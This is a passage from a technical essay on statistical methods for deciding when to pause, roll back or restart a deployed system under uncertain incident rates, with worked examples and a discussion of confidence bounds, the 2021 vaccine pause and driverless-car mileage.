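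$$\frac{3-1000\times 0.01}{1-0.9\times 0.99}\approx -64$$

This is below −56, so the robust policy continues through warnings. Uncertainty has made the operator less willing to intervene. The reversal occurs once the upper end of the earlier version's incident-rate range exceeds about 0.9%.

The effect of uncertainty can also reverse in the hospital study. With a limit on ICU occupancy, the robust choice can be to transfer fewer patients, because transfers use up the beds that the limit protects. Suppose the hospital wants the lowest mortality with average occupancy no higher than 72%. At the point estimates, it would choose a cut-off of 5. In the worst case within the narrowest uncertainty set, however, that cut-off would lead to an occupancy of 74.0%. To stay within the limit even then, the hospital has to choose 6, which keeps occupancy at 71.9%.

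Economists have found the same pattern in optimal stopping, the study of when to end a process and collect a payoff. They usually apply Gilboa and Schmeidler's lowest-average rule to a set of priors. In 2009 Frank Riedel extended optimal stopping theory to such sets, provided the decision maker can revise the priors consistently over time. If the payoff is known at the time of stopping, the logic of the four steps applies, and someone with a set of priors stops no later than someone who holds any single prior from that set.

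Kiyohiko Nishimura and Hiroyuki Ozaki showed that ambiguity can lead to earlier stopping in one model and later stopping in another. In their 2004 model of job search, an unemployed worker can accept a known wage or wait for uncertain offers. More ambiguity about the offers makes the worker accept a lower wage, and so stop searching sooner. In their 2007 model of investment, a firm can keep its money or commit it to a project with uncertain profits. More ambiguity about the profits makes the firm wait longer, because stopping in this model means investing, which exposes the firm to the uncertainty.

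Jianjun Miao and Neng Wang combined these cases in 2011 and showed that ambiguity can hasten or delay stopping, depending on whether the payoff from continuing or the payoff after stopping is more ambiguous. An operator deciding whether to roll back therefore needs a range for the earlier version as well as for the current one. The earlier version's payoff may be close to certain if it was used for years, but not if it ran for only a few weeks or would return to changed conditions.

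### Repairing, replacing and scrapping

A rollback to a well-known version replaces an uncertain future with a nearly certain one. After a pause for repairs, the same system starts again and much of the uncertainty returns. Manufacturers face a similar choice when a part wears out. They can scrap it for a fixed sum, or restore it and put it back into service.

Zhu and colleagues model this choice for parts such as those in jet engines. At each inspection, the owner keeps the part running, remanufactures it or scraps it. Remanufacturing takes one period, has a fixed cost and returns the part to a like-new condition, but the part wears out faster each time. Under their conditions, the best robust policy is to remanufacture the part whenever its condition reaches a cut-off, up to a certain number of times. After that, the owner scraps the part when its condition reaches a cut-off.

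They find that with a wider uncertainty set that contains the original one, the owner scraps the part sooner and remanufactures it fewer times before scrapping becomes the better option. This agrees with the hospital theorem, because the scrap payment is certain. The owner also waits longer to remanufacture, because a remanufactured part's future is uncertain too.

The remanufacturing result requires that, in the worst case, a part just short of the cut-off has no chance of staying in its current condition for another period. Many real parts would not meet this requirement. Without it, uncertainty can also lead to earlier repairs.

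The running example shows both possibilities. Suppose that after a warning the operator can pause for one period and pay for a repair that always returns the system to normal. At the midpoints of the ranges, repairing is better than continuing if the repair costs less than about 22. An operator who uses maximin would pay at most about 19, because a repaired system is worth 0.9 × 20.9 in the worst case and rollback is worth 0 for certain. If the repair costs 20, the nominal policy is to repair the system and the robust policy is to scrap it by rolling back.

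The result changes if the operator must keep the system in service and cannot roll back. Continuing through warnings is then so bad in the worst case that the operator would pay up to 46 for the repair, more than twice as much as at the midpoints of the ranges. Maximin therefore makes repair more attractive relative to continuing, but less attractive relative to a safe exit.

Machine replacement works the same way. A new machine of the same model wears out at the same uncertain rate, so replacement delays the worn states in which failures are likely but does not remove the uncertainty. Whether a wider range for that rate calls for earlier replacement depends on how much of the possible loss comes from those worn states and how much would remain with a new machine.

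### Separate limits for stopping and restarting

A paused system also needs a rule for when it should run again. Using the same limit for pausing and restarting is right if restarting takes no money, time or work. A robotaxi company, for example, would then stop freeway service above a certain level of risk and resume it below that level. In practice, however, restarting may require inspections, staff, new approvals or a gradual return to full service.

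Suppose the risk comes from outside the system, such as the amount of road construction, and the operator can observe it even during a pause. The incident rate if the system runs is 0.2%, 0.6%, 1.0%, 1.4% or 1.8% per period. Each period, this rate moves up or down one level with equal chance, but stays put if the move would take it past the lowest or highest level. Running earns 10, an incident costs 1,000 but does not end the service, a pause earns nothing, and the discount factor is 0.9.

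Let $f(x)$ be the expected earnings from running at risk level $x$, after subtracting expected harm, and let $c$ be the cost of restarting. Let $D(x)$ be how much better off the operator is at level $x$ with a system that is already running than with a paused one. The advantage of running for the coming period is then

$$d(x)=f(x)+\gamma\,\mathbb E\big[D(x')\big],\qquad D(x)=\min\{c,\max\{0,d(x)\}\}$$

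where $x'$ is next period's level. $D$ can't exceed $c$, because the operator of a paused system can always pay $c$ to restart it, and it can't fall below 0, because the operator of a running system can always pause it for free. The operator should stop a running system when $d(x)$ is below 0 and restart a paused one when $d(x)$ is above $c$. In between, a running system should keep running and a paused system should stay paused.

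With no restart cost, both limits equal the break-even rate of 1%. The table shows how they move apart as the cost rises. The two right-hand columns assume that the operator uses maximin and that each incident rate could be 0.3 percentage points higher than its estimate.

| Restart cost | Rates known: stop at | Restart at | Rates uncertain: stop at | Restart at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.4% | 0.6% | 1.0% | 0.2% |
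| 20 | 1.4% | 0.2% | 1.4% | never |
| 30 | 1.8% | 0.2% | 1.4% | never |

When the rates are known and restarting costs 20, the operator should keep a running system on at an incident rate of 1.0% but leave a paused one off at 0.6%. These decisions are consistent because restarting costs as much as the system earns in two periods without incidents, and the risk may soon rise again.

The economist Avinash Dixit analyzed this gap in 1989 for firms that enter and leave a market. He found that even small entry costs can keep firms from reversing a decision over a wide range of prices, an effect economists call hysteresis.

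In this example, uncertainty makes the operator stop at the same level of risk or sooner and restart later, because a pause is worth exactly 0 and only running involves unknown harm. With a restart cost of 20, the stopping limit stays the same, but there is no longer any level of risk at which the operator would restart. Even at the lowest level, being able to run again is worth only about 16 in the worst case, which is less than the restart cost. A pause intended as temporary then becomes permanent, unless evidence from tests or similar systems narrows the range or the operator finds a way to lower the restart cost.

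## How many incidents are enough?

Seven incidents in about 575 warning periods would give the range of 0.5% to 2.5% that the running example uses for the warning state. An operator who uses maximin can't continue through warnings on that record, because the upper end of the range would have to be below 1.38% (rounded to 1.4% earlier). How much longer the record has to be depends mostly on how far the true rate is from 1.38%.

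### From a count to a range

Suppose the operator fixes the number of periods $n$ in advance and then counts $k$ incidents. A system with a high incident rate could produce a low count, but only by luck. The upper end of the range is the rate at which this luck becomes too improbable to accept. If each period has the same independent chance of an incident, the upper end $p_U$ solves

$$\sum_{j=0}^{k}\binom{n}{j}\,p_U^{\,j}\,(1-p_U)^{n-j}=\alpha$$

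The left side is the probability of $k$ or fewer incidents at the rate $p_U$. The lower end comes from the probability of $k$ or more incidents. Charles Clopper and Egon Pearson published this method in 1934. With α = 2.5% at each end it gives a 95% range, and with α = 5% at the upper end alone it gives a 95% upper bound, which is enough to apply maximin to an incident rate.

The method works whatever the true rate is. The upper end falls below the true rate only if the count is so low that, at the true rate, the probability of a count that low or lower was less than α. All such counts together have a probability of at most α, and usually somewhat less because counts are whole numbers.

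For exposure such as miles or doses, the operator can use the Poisson distribution, which describes independent incidents that occur at a constant rate. The upper end for the *expected number* of incidents, λ, then solves

$$\sum_{j=0}^{k}e^{-\lambda}\,\frac{\lambda^{j}}{j!}=\alpha$$

Dividing λ by the exposure gives the rate. When incidents are rare, the two methods nearly agree. For six incidents in 860 periods, their 95% upper bounds are both between about 1.37% and 1.38%.

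With no incidents, the first equation becomes $(1-p_U)^n=0.05$. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so the upper bound is close to $3/n$, which is known as the rule of three. In the one-state example, where the break-even rate was 1%, an operator who uses maximin could continue after 299 periods with no incidents, or after 473 periods with one.

The table gives exact Poisson results. To turn them into rates, divide by the exposure.

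| Incidents | 95% range for the expected number | Upper end ÷ lower end | 95% upper bound alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0–3.7 | – | 3.0 |
| 1 | 0.025–5.6 | 220 | 4.7 |
| 3 | 0.62–8.8 | 14 | 7.8 |
| 10 | 4.8–18.4 | 3.8 | 17.0 |
| 30 | 20.2–42.8 | 2.1 | 40.7 |
| 100 | 81.4–121.6 | 1.5 | 118.1 |

The ratio in the third column depends only on the number of incidents, so ten incidents in a thousand miles leave the rate as uncertain, in relative terms, as ten in a billion miles. After a single incident, the operator barely knows the rate's order of magnitude.

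The textbook range, the estimate plus or minus two standard errors, fails badly here. With no observed incidents it runs from 0 to 0, which implies that incidents are impossible. In *What Are the Odds?*, Meggendorfer, Weininger and Wienhöft (2024) reject this formula and several popular alternatives because their ranges can contain the true probability less often than the stated confidence level. They recommend the Clopper-Pearson range or a corrected version of the Wilson score range, and found Clopper-Pearson the narrower of the two for probabilities near 0 or 1.

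All of these ranges assume that the operator calculates only once, at an exposure fixed in advance. Operators need wider ranges if they recalculate after every review and act as soon as the result looks good, or if their incidents come in clusters.

### The running example

If the true incident rate in the warning state is 0.7%, about half the line, 860 warning periods would produce six incidents on average. That puts the upper bound just below 1.38%, so the robust policy continues through warnings. If the true rate is 2.5%, 440 periods would produce about eleven incidents, which puts the *lower* 95% bound above the line.

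These figures assume an average record, and an operator may well get a worse one. At a true rate of 0.7%, the chance of six or fewer incidents in 860 periods is only about 60%. For a 90% chance of a verdict at that rate, the operator should plan for about 1,940 periods and expect 13 or 14 incidents. At a rate of 2.5%, the operator should plan for about 1,265 periods and expect 32 incidents.

The plan can state in advance what each count will mean:

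| Planned warning periods | Below the line | Undecided | Above the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 860 | 0–6 incidents | 7–18 | 19 or more |
| 1,940 | 0–18 incidents | 19–35 | 36 or more |

Under maximin, an "undecided" result still means rolling back on a warning, because the upper end of the range is above the line. A count in the last column also means that more data about this rate probably won't change the decision.

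A general formula follows from a convenient property of Poisson counts, which is that the square root of a count has a standard deviation of about one half whatever the rate. Let ρ be the true rate and ρ* the line. The expected number of incidents needed is roughly

$$\frac{(z_\alpha+z_\beta)^2}{4\,\big(1-\sqrt{\rho^*/\rho}\,\big)^2}$$

where $z_\alpha$ is 1.645 for 95% confidence and $z_\beta$ is 1.28 for a 90% chance of a verdict. Dividing by ρ gives the exposure. In both cases above, the formula is within 3% of the exact answer, though it is rougher when only a few incidents are needed.

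| True rate as a share of the line | Expected incidents for a 90% chance of a verdict |
|---|---|
| 25% | 2 |
| 50% | 13 |
| 80% | 150 |
| 90% | 730 |
| 125% | 190 |
| 200% | 25 |

So no fixed number of incidents is enough. A few can settle the matter if the system is much safer than it needs to be, while hundreds may not if it is only slightly safer. In the running example, a true rate at the midpoint of 1.5% would be just 9% above the line, and showing this would take about 1,200 incidents in 80,000 warning periods. Few operators would wait that long. But near the break-even rate, continuing and rolling back are worth almost the same, so a wrong choice costs little. (The maximin line is stricter than the break-even rate, so this comfort applies only if the other ranges are narrow.)

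Collecting the data also causes losses. Each incident in this model ends a deployment, so the record must come from many copies of the system. At a rate of 2.5%, the operator loses 15 per warning period on average, or 6,600 over 440 warning periods, which is more than 300 times the guaranteed value of one deployment. An operator following the robust policy wouldn't collect this record, because they would roll back at the first warning and never observe what happens afterwards. A supervised trial could avoid these losses. With the payoffs of the trial described earlier, 4 per period and a loss of 100 per incident, the operator would still earn an average of 1.5 per period at a rate of 2.5%. However, supervision may change the incident rate.

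### Why Hoeffding bounds waste data on rare events

Many algorithms that learn Markov decision processes use a simpler range, which follows from an inequality that Wassily Hoeffding published in 1963. It extends equally far on both sides of the observed frequency:

$$\frac{k}{n}\;\pm\;\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}$$

Here δ is the allowed chance of a miss. The number of incidents doesn't affect the width, so after 860 periods a 95% range extends 4.6 percentage points each way whether the operator saw six incidents or four hundred. With six incidents, the upper end is 5.3%, compared with 1.5% for the two-sided Clopper-Pearson range.

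The one-sided Hoeffding bound needs about 32,800 periods instead of 860 to fall below 1.38% when the observed rate is 0.7%. With no incidents, it needs about 15,000 periods instead of 299 to reach 1%.

Hoeffding's inequality uses only the fact that each observation lies between 0 and 1, so it has to allow for the most variable case, a 50% chance, where the variance is 0.25. At a 0.7% chance the variance is about 0.007, or 36 times smaller, but the bound stays the same.

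In tests by Meggendorfer and colleagues, replacing Hoeffding with Clopper-Pearson, with no other change, reduced the number of samples by a factor of only 1.2 to 1.44. But they planned for the worst case, an observed frequency of one half, where Hoeffding does best. The reduction is far larger for rare incidents, as the calculations above show.

They also combined several improvements and applied them to nine questions about standard models. The improved method needed 2 to 134 times fewer samples to match the old method's precision. At the high end, 455 samples were as good as 61,140. Much of the reduction came from not estimating probabilities that can't affect the answer. An operator can likewise leave out of the model any distinction between states that would never change the decision.

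### Splitting the error budget

So far the whole 5% chance of error has gone to one number, the incident rate in warning. The line of 1.38% also relies on three other limits: at most a 0.5% chance of an incident in normal, at most a 15% chance of a warning, and at least a 20% chance of recovery. If all four come from data, they have to share the 5%, because their chances of error add up.

With an equal split, each limit may have a 1.25% chance of being wrong. The chance that any of them is wrong is then at most 5%, even if the errors are related, as they are when two limits come from the same warning periods. *PAC Statistical Model Checking for Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Games* (Ashok, Křetínský and Weininger, 2019) splits the error budget over all relevant transitions in this way. Earlier algorithms with comparable guarantees could take longer than the age of the universe on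 a model with a handful of states.

The running example has six transitions but needs only four limits, because the chance of staying in the same state is whatever remains. With an error allowance of 1.25% for each limit, the average record at a true rate of 0.7% must grow from six incidents in 860 warning periods to ten in about 1,430. An operator who also wants the best-case value needs both ends of each range, and therefore eight limits.

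But the extra warning periods also show how often the system recovers. If it recovers 30% of the time, about 1,140 warning periods are enough to raise the lower bound on the chance of recovery from the 20% assumed so far to 26.9%. That raises the threshold for the incident rate to about 1.5%, and eight incidents in those periods are then enough.

The shares need not be equal either. Recovery is common and easy to estimate, while incidents are rare, so it makes sense to give most of the budget to the incident rate. With 4% for the incident rate in warning and a third of a percent for each of the other limits, six incidents in 860 periods are enough again, provided the record in the normal state supports its two limits at that stricter level. The operator must fix the shares before looking at the data, because otherwise it could choose the split that gives the answer it wants.

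Meggendorfer and colleagues point out a further way to reduce the number of samples. Samples from different state-action pairs are independent, so the probabilities that each pair's estimate is right can be multiplied. With two pairs and a total error probability of 5%, each pair may have an error probability of 2.53% instead of 2.5%. In their tests, this reduced the number of samples by about 1%.

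Dividing the budget more finely increases the amount of data needed only slowly. After $n$ periods with no incidents, the upper bound is $\ln(1/\delta)/n$, where $\delta$ is the share of the budget for that limit. A share of 5% gives about $3/n$, the rule of three. If the operator divides 5% among 600 ranges, the 3 becomes 9.4, so each range needs about three times as many clean periods. Dividing the data is a bigger problem, because a model with 200 states needs a separate record for every state, and some of those states may occur only a few times a year.

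If the allowed error probability isn't divided among the ranges, a large set of ranges is likely to include at least one that misses its true value. The hospital study, for example, used a 95% interval for each of 130 probabilities. If each interval had exactly 95% coverage, six or seven would miss their true values on average, so the set as a whole would almost certainly exclude the true model.

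### Why the value bound inherits the confidence

If every range contains its true probability, the true model belongs to the uncertainty set. The theorem for interval value iteration then applies, and the robust policy earns at least its computed lower bound. The bound can therefore be wrong only if at least one range misses, which has a probability of at most 5%:

$$\Pr\big(V^{\pi}_{\text{true}}\ge \underline V\big)\;\ge\;\Pr(\text{all ranges are right})\;\ge\;1-\delta$$

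Here π is the robust policy, $V^{\pi}_{\text{true}}$ is its value in the true model, and δ is now the total error budget. The actual confidence is often higher, since a true rate can fall outside its range on the harmless side.

The guarantee holds even though the operator chooses the policy after seeing the data. Normally, if someone compares many policies on one record and picks the one that looks best, its estimated value is probably too high, because luck helped it look best. Here, if the ranges are right, the lower bounds for all policies hold at the same time, so the chosen policy's bound holds however the operator picked it.

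*Robust Anytime Learning of Markov Decision Processes* (Suilen, Parker and colleagues, 2022) tested several learning methods on problems such as a betting game, a slippery grid and an aircraft collision problem, comparing each policy's predicted value with its value in the true model. Policies based on point estimates were particularly prone to fall short of their predicted value. Robust policies based on ranges were generally conservative, with some exceptions.

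### Ranges that adapt faster but guarantee less

The preferred method, which uses neither Hoeffding nor Clopper-Pearson, starts with a very wide range for every transition and treats it as if it rested on a few earlier observations (five to ten in the experiments). New data then pull both ends toward the observed frequency. If the data fall outside the current range, the method gives the old range less weight, so it can recover from a bad start.

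With these settings, a record of $k$ events in $N$ observations, processed all at once, gives a range from about $k/(N+10)$ to $(k+10)/(N+10)$. Six incidents in 860 warning periods give a range of 0.7% to 1.8%. For rare incidents, the upper end is higher, and so more cautious, than a 95% upper bound until the record contains about 30 incidents, and lower after that.

The same formula gives ranges that are much too narrow for common events. For 258 recoveries in 860 periods, it gives a range of 29.7% to 30.8%. If the true chance of recovery is 30%, a range calculated this way would miss it about two times in three. The width shrinks in proportion to the number of observations, while the error due to chance shrinks only in proportion to the square root of that number. The ranges therefore have no stated confidence level, although they eventually converge on the true value.

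In exchange, this method learns quickly. It was the first to find an optimal policy in every environment tested. Suilen and colleagues also limit how much weight old data can accumulate, which lets the method follow changes in the system. When they swapped the probabilities in one environment partway through, only this method found the best policy both before and after the change. It is therefore a good choice for finding a good policy in a changing system, but not for certifying a limit on harm.

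They also tested Hoeffding ranges, but their printed formula needs correcting before use. It divides the width of each range by the number of transitions, when it should divide the allowed error by that number. In the running example, the printed formula would give a 95% range for the chance of recovery, estimated from 860 warning periods, that extends only 0.8 percentage points each way. If the true chance were 30%, the range would miss it more than half the time.

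### Six cases in 6.8 million doses

On April 13, 2021, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the Food and Drug Administration recommended pausing use of Johnson & Johnson's Covid-19 vaccine. They cited six cases of a rare, severe type of blood clot in the brain, with low levels of blood platelets, among more than 6.8 million doses. All six patients were women between 18 and 48.

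Six cases in 6.8 million doses is a rate of 0.9 per million, with an exact 95% range from 0.3 to 1.9. The top of that range is six times the bottom, but it is still very low.

Most of those doses went to people outside the group in which the cases occurred, so the total may be the wrong exposure to use. By April 23, when the agencies lifted the pause, the count had risen to 15 cases in about 8 million doses. Thirteen were in women aged 18 to 49, a rate of about 7 per million doses given to that group, which implies that these women had received a little under a quarter of all doses. If their share was the same on April 13, the first six cases give a range of 1.4 to 8.2 per million for them.

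The choice of exposure could have changed the decision. Other vaccines were available in the United States, so the benefit of continuing was only the protection people would lose by waiting for one of them. Suppose waiting would have given a young woman an extra 5-in-a-million chance of an equally serious outcome from Covid-19, making the break-even rate 5 per million. The range for all recipients lies well below 5 per million, so the agencies should have continued. The range for younger women includes it, so the data could not show whether continuing was better for them, and under maximin the agencies would have paused the vaccine for that group.

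An analyst who picks the narrower group because the cases fall in it will tend to overstate its rate, and the 95% no longer holds exactly. In this case, later reports supported the choice.

The pause also produced information, because the record can keep growing after exposure stops if harm is delayed. This is an exception to the earlier section's argument that a stopped system adds nothing to its record. Nine more cases came to light in ten days because clots take days to appear and reports take longer. The April 13 range was too low because it counted all the doses but not yet all the cases they would cause, an error that no confidence level accounts for. By April 23, the rate for all recipients was 1.9 per million, already at the upper end of that range. Use resumed with a warning about the risk for women under 50.

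### 275 million miles

For very rare harms, the rule of three requires a very large amount of exposure. In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation asked how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they kill people no more often than human drivers do. The US rate in 2013 was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show this with 95% confidence, the cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death, which is three divided by that rate. Many people at the time took this to mean that test driving could never settle the question before deployment.

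Ten years later, one fleet has covered almost that distance. Loupia (2026) reported in *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus* that Waymo's cars had driven 271 million miles without a driver. If no deaths counted against the system, the upper bound on its death rate would be 1.11 per 100 million miles, just short of the goal. With one death, the bound would be 1.75, and the fleet would need about 435 million miles to meet the goal.

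Whether a death counts is not always obvious. CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026) reported on a crash in Dallas in August, after the period these miles cover. A car struck a man, who then hit a Waymo in the opposite lane and died. Waymo (2026) compares crashes regardless of fault, so such a death would count under its rule, but someone measuring how often the software causes deaths might leave it out. With counts this low, including or excluding one death changes the required mileage by 160 million miles.

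Less severe crashes are common enough to estimate the reduction fairly precisely. Waymo's safety page reports 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or worse than human drivers would have had, a difference of 55, which implies about 3 crashes where about 58 would be expected. The exact range for a count of 3 is 0.6 to 8.8, so the reduction is between about 85% and 99% if we treat the human figure as known. For crashes with any injury, the company reports 82% fewer, a difference of 841. That implies about 185 crashes where about 1,026 would be expected, and a reduction of between 79% and 84%.

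These are a company's figures about its own cars, but an outside study reached a similar conclusion. In about 50 million driverless miles, *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, counted 64 crashes likely serious enough to report to the police. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers in independent safety* (2026) gives the rates as 1.28 per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers. The exact range for Waymo's rate is 1.0 to 1.6. With a gap this large, about 3 million miles would have given a 90% chance of showing that Waymo's rate was lower.

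An operator can therefore learn much sooner from frequent, milder incidents than from deaths. But fewer crashes do not guarantee proportionally fewer deaths, because a system could avoid small collisions and still fail badly in a rare situation. Waymo's comparison also covers only surface streets, not the freeways where it paused its service.

### What one death does to the mileage

The 275-million-mile figure is based on no prior knowledge of the car's safety. Engineers usually know something from simulations, design reviews and tests of backup systems. A Bayesian prior can include this knowledge, but when failures are this rare, the answer depends heavily on parts of the prior that nobody can justify.

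*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) uses a method called conservative Bayesian inference. The assessor states only a confidence θ that the system meets an engineering goal ε, and a rate so low that no real system could beat it. Many priors fit these statements, and the method uses the one that least supports the claim. It resembles maximin, but takes the worst case over priors instead of rates.

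Suppose the claim is that the death rate is below $p$, and the goal ε is stricter than $p$. With no deaths, the worst prior puts all the confidence exactly at the goal and all the doubt just above $p$, where it is hardest to rule out. The mileage needed for a final confidence $c$ is then approximately

$$n\approx\frac{1}{p-\varepsilon}\,\ln\!\left(\frac{c}{1-c}\cdot\frac{1-\theta}{\theta}\right)$$

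Zhao and colleagues set the goal at a hundredth of the human death rate. An assessor who starts out 90% confident that the car meets that goal needs 69 million miles without a death, a quarter of the RAND figure, while one who starts out 10% confident needs 476 million.

The result is very different after one death. The table applies their general formula to the same claim, using their lowest possible rate of one death in 10¹⁵ miles.

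| Method | No deaths | One death |
|---|---|---|
| Exact Poisson bound | 275 million miles | 435 million miles |
| Conservative Bayesian, 90% prior confidence | 69 million | 1.6 billion |
| Conservative Bayesian, 10% prior confidence | 476 million | 2.0 billion |

One death multiplies the mileage by 1.6 under the exact method and by more than 20 for the confident assessor. The worst prior has changed. It now places the 90% confidence at the lowest possible rate, where a death would be almost a miracle, so a single death nearly refutes the favorable belief. For a stricter claim of 4.12 deaths per billion miles, the paper itself gives 3.9 billion miles after one death. (Its "classical" figure of 243 million for that case is only the distance at which one death would be expected. An exact 95% bound requires about 1.15 billion.)

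So the mileage required after a death depends heavily on the lowest rate assumed possible, even though that number looks unimportant. Raising it from one in 10¹⁵ miles to one in 10¹² reduces the confident assessor's requirement from 1.6 billion miles to about 920 million. No one can check either rate on the road. The method is still useful for exposing this dependence, which an ordinary prior would hide, but the mileages it gives after a death are best read as a warning that the assessor's original confidence should be re-examined.

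A company might call the death bad luck and ask for more test miles to restore its earlier claim. The number of miles it needs depends on its record before the death. As that record grows, the extra distance approaches 1/ε, or about 9.2 billion miles for this goal.

After a software update, an assessor must decide how much the old version's record still counts. Suppose the old version drove 69 million miles without a death, enough to satisfy the confident assessor. If that assessor were certain that the new version was no worse, no further miles would be needed. With 99% confidence, the assessor would need about 19 million more miles, and with 80% confidence about 170 million, which is more than the 69 million needed for the old version. The assessor started with 90% confidence that the old version met the strict goal, but has only a weaker belief that the new version is no worse than the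 old one. An operator who has good direct evidence about the new version should therefore use that evidence as well as the comparison with the old one.

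## How should the threshold be updated as incidents arrive?

Few operators wait for a planned total of 860 warning periods before looking at the record. Most recalculate the range at every review and act once it looks decisive. This breaks the guarantee of an ordinary confidence interval, which covers only one look, because each further look adds another chance that random variation will make the range look decisive.

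In the running example, suppose the true incident rate in the warning state is just above 1.38%, the highest rate at which maximin lets the system run through warnings. The operator recalculates the exact 95% upper bound after every warning period and lets the system run as soon as the bound falls below 1.38%, which would be a mistake. With no incidents, the bound first falls below 1.38% after 217 periods, and the chance of no incidents by then is 5%. With one incident, it can do so after about 345 periods, which adds 2.6 percentage points to the chance of a mistake. By 860 periods, that chance has reached about 14%, compared with 5% if the operator had checked the bound only once, at that point.

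### Why the range eventually misses

If the operator never stops looking, the chance of a miss rises to 100%. An ordinary 95% range extends about two standard errors to each side of the observed frequency, however long the record is. The law of the iterated logarithm, which Aleksandr Khinchin proved for coin tosses in 1924, describes how far the frequency strays from the truth over an endless record. After $n$ observations, the largest errors are about

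$$\sqrt{2\ln\ln n}$$

standard errors, and errors of nearly this size keep recurring forever. The factor is about 2.0 after a thousand observations and 2.3 after a million. It grows very slowly but has no upper limit, so it eventually exceeds any fixed number of standard errors.

In *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes*, Kueffner, Meggendorfer and colleagues (2026) show how this affects programs that learn an MDP from samples. Such a program typically draws samples, computes ranges, solves the interval MDP, and repeats until the range for the answer is narrow enough.

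In their example, a system reaches its goal in two steps. The first step succeeds with probability $p$ and the second always succeeds, so the chance of reaching the goal is $p$. Suppose the program has sampled the second step so rarely that the range for that step's success probability is still 0 to 1, while data on the first step keep coming in. The range for the whole system then runs from 0 to $U$, the upper end of the first step's range. If the required width is $p$, the program stops as soon as $U$ falls below $p$, which is when the range misses the true value. By the law of the iterated logarithm, $U$ always falls below $p$ eventually, so the program always returns a wrong range.

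The example is contrived, but the same gap invalidates the correctness proofs of six earlier works, including Suilen and colleagues' study of robust learning. Ashok and colleagues avoided the gap in their written method by dividing the error budget among the repetitions, but their program did not divide the budget properly.

It is less clear how much harm this has done. Kueffner and colleagues found no existing program based on Hoeffding's inequality that fails reliably, because the inequality gives such wide ranges. When the chance of an incident is 0.7%, a 95% Hoeffding range extends about 16 standard errors each way, and an estimate is almost never that far off by chance. An operator who switches to the narrower Clopper-Pearson range to reduce the amount of data needed loses this accidental protection.

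### Dividing the error budget among reviews

The simplest fix is to also split the error budget among the reviews. With ten planned reviews and a total budget of 5%, each review uses a 99.5% range.

If the number of reviews is open, the shares must shrink so that their sum never exceeds the total. Review number $i$ can receive

$$\delta_i=\frac{6}{\pi^2}\cdot\frac{\delta}{i^2}$$

which gives the first review 3.0% of error, the second 0.76% and the tenth 0.03%.

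Halving the share each time also keeps the sum within the budget, but it uses up the budget too fast. Suppose the operator reviews the record every 100 periods and no incident ever occurs. Each review adds 100 clean periods but also halves the allowed error. These two effects nearly cancel, so the upper bound never falls below about 0.69%. Kueffner and colleagues prove more generally that halving with evenly spaced reviews prevents the ranges from converging on the true value.

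Clinical trials often use a refined version with a fixed number of planned looks. Lindon and Malek (2022), in *Anytime-Valid Inference for Multinomial Count Data*, point out two drawbacks for systems in use. The looks happen at set sample sizes, while operators hold reviews on set dates. An operator who reaches the last look without a verdict also can't add more data to the test. Whether these drawbacks matter depends on how the data arrive, and Schultzberg and Ankargren, in *Choosing a Sequential Testing Framework*, advise experimenters to consider whether they receive data in batches or as a stream.

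### A score that stays valid at every look

A confidence sequence is a series of ranges that, with a stated probability, all contain the true rate, no matter how often the operator checks. One way to build it is to start with a score for a single question, such as whether the rate in warning is 1.38% or higher.

Call the rate under test $q$ and the rate the operator hopes for $r$, here 0.7%. The score starts at 1. Every incident multiplies it by $r/q$, and every clean period multiplies it by $(1-r)/(1-q)$. After $k$ incidents in $n$ periods it is

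$$M_n=\left(\frac{r}{q}\right)^{k}\left(\frac{1-r}{1-q}\right)^{n-k}$$

The score is a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the record if the rate is $r$ divided by its probability if the rate is $q$. In the example, an incident roughly halves the score and a clean period raises it by 0.69%, so it takes about 99 clean periods to make up for one incident.

If the true rate is $q$, the average factor per period is

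$$q\cdot\frac{r}{q}+(1-q)\cdot\frac{1-r}{1-q}=r+(1-r)=1$$

so the score has no tendency to rise. Mathematicians call such a process a martingale. It behaves like the money of a gambler who plays fair games and can't go into debt. If the true rate is above $q$, the average factor is below 1 and the games favor the house.

In 1939 Jean Ville proved that such a gambler, starting with 1, has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20. Suppose the gambler stops on reaching 20. Fair games keep the average holding at 1, and if more than one gambler in 20 stopped with at least 20, the average would exceed 1. This limit holds however often the score is checked, so an operator who waits for it to reach 20 before ruling out rates of 1.38% or more is wrong at most 5% of the time.

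After six incidents in 860 periods, the score is about 6. If incidents continue at the same pace, it reaches 20 after about 1,450 periods and ten incidents. With no incidents, it would reach 20 after 436 periods, twice as many as the single-look bound requires.

The score also depends on the guess $r$. If the true rate is between about 1.0% and 1.38%, the score shrinks over time and will probably never reach 20, even though the system is safe enough.

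A mixture avoids this by averaging the score over many possible values of $r$. With a beta distribution as the weighting, the average has a closed form:

$$M_n(q)=\frac{B(a+k,\;b+n-k)}{B(a,b)}\cdot\frac{1}{q^{k}(1-q)^{n-k}}$$

$B$ is the beta function, and $a$ and $b$ set the weighting. To get a 95% range, the operator computes this score for every rate $q$ and keeps the rates whose score is at most 20.

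For exposure such as miles, Lindon and Kallus (2024), in *Anytime-Valid Continuous-Time Confidence Processes for Inhomogeneous Poisson Processes*, give a similar formula. In its simplest form, the range contains every expected number of incidents $L$ for which

$$\frac{k!\;e^{L}}{(1+L)^{k+1}}\le 20$$

Dividing by the exposure gives the rate. If the rate varies over time, this range is still valid and covers the average rate so far.

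The table shows how far the range for six incidents in 860 periods widens.

| Method | Valid for | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Clopper-Pearson | One look, fixed in advance | 0.26–1.5% |
| Clopper-Pearson, equal shares | Ten planned reviews | 0.15–1.9% |
| Clopper-Pearson, equal shares | A hundred planned reviews | 0.10–2.3% |
| Lindon and Kallus's formula | Every moment | 0.10–1.9% |
| Beta mixture, all rates weighted equally | Every review | 0.08–2.5% |
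| Beta mixture, average rate of 1% ($a$ = 1, $b$ = 99) | Every review | 0.16–1.8% |

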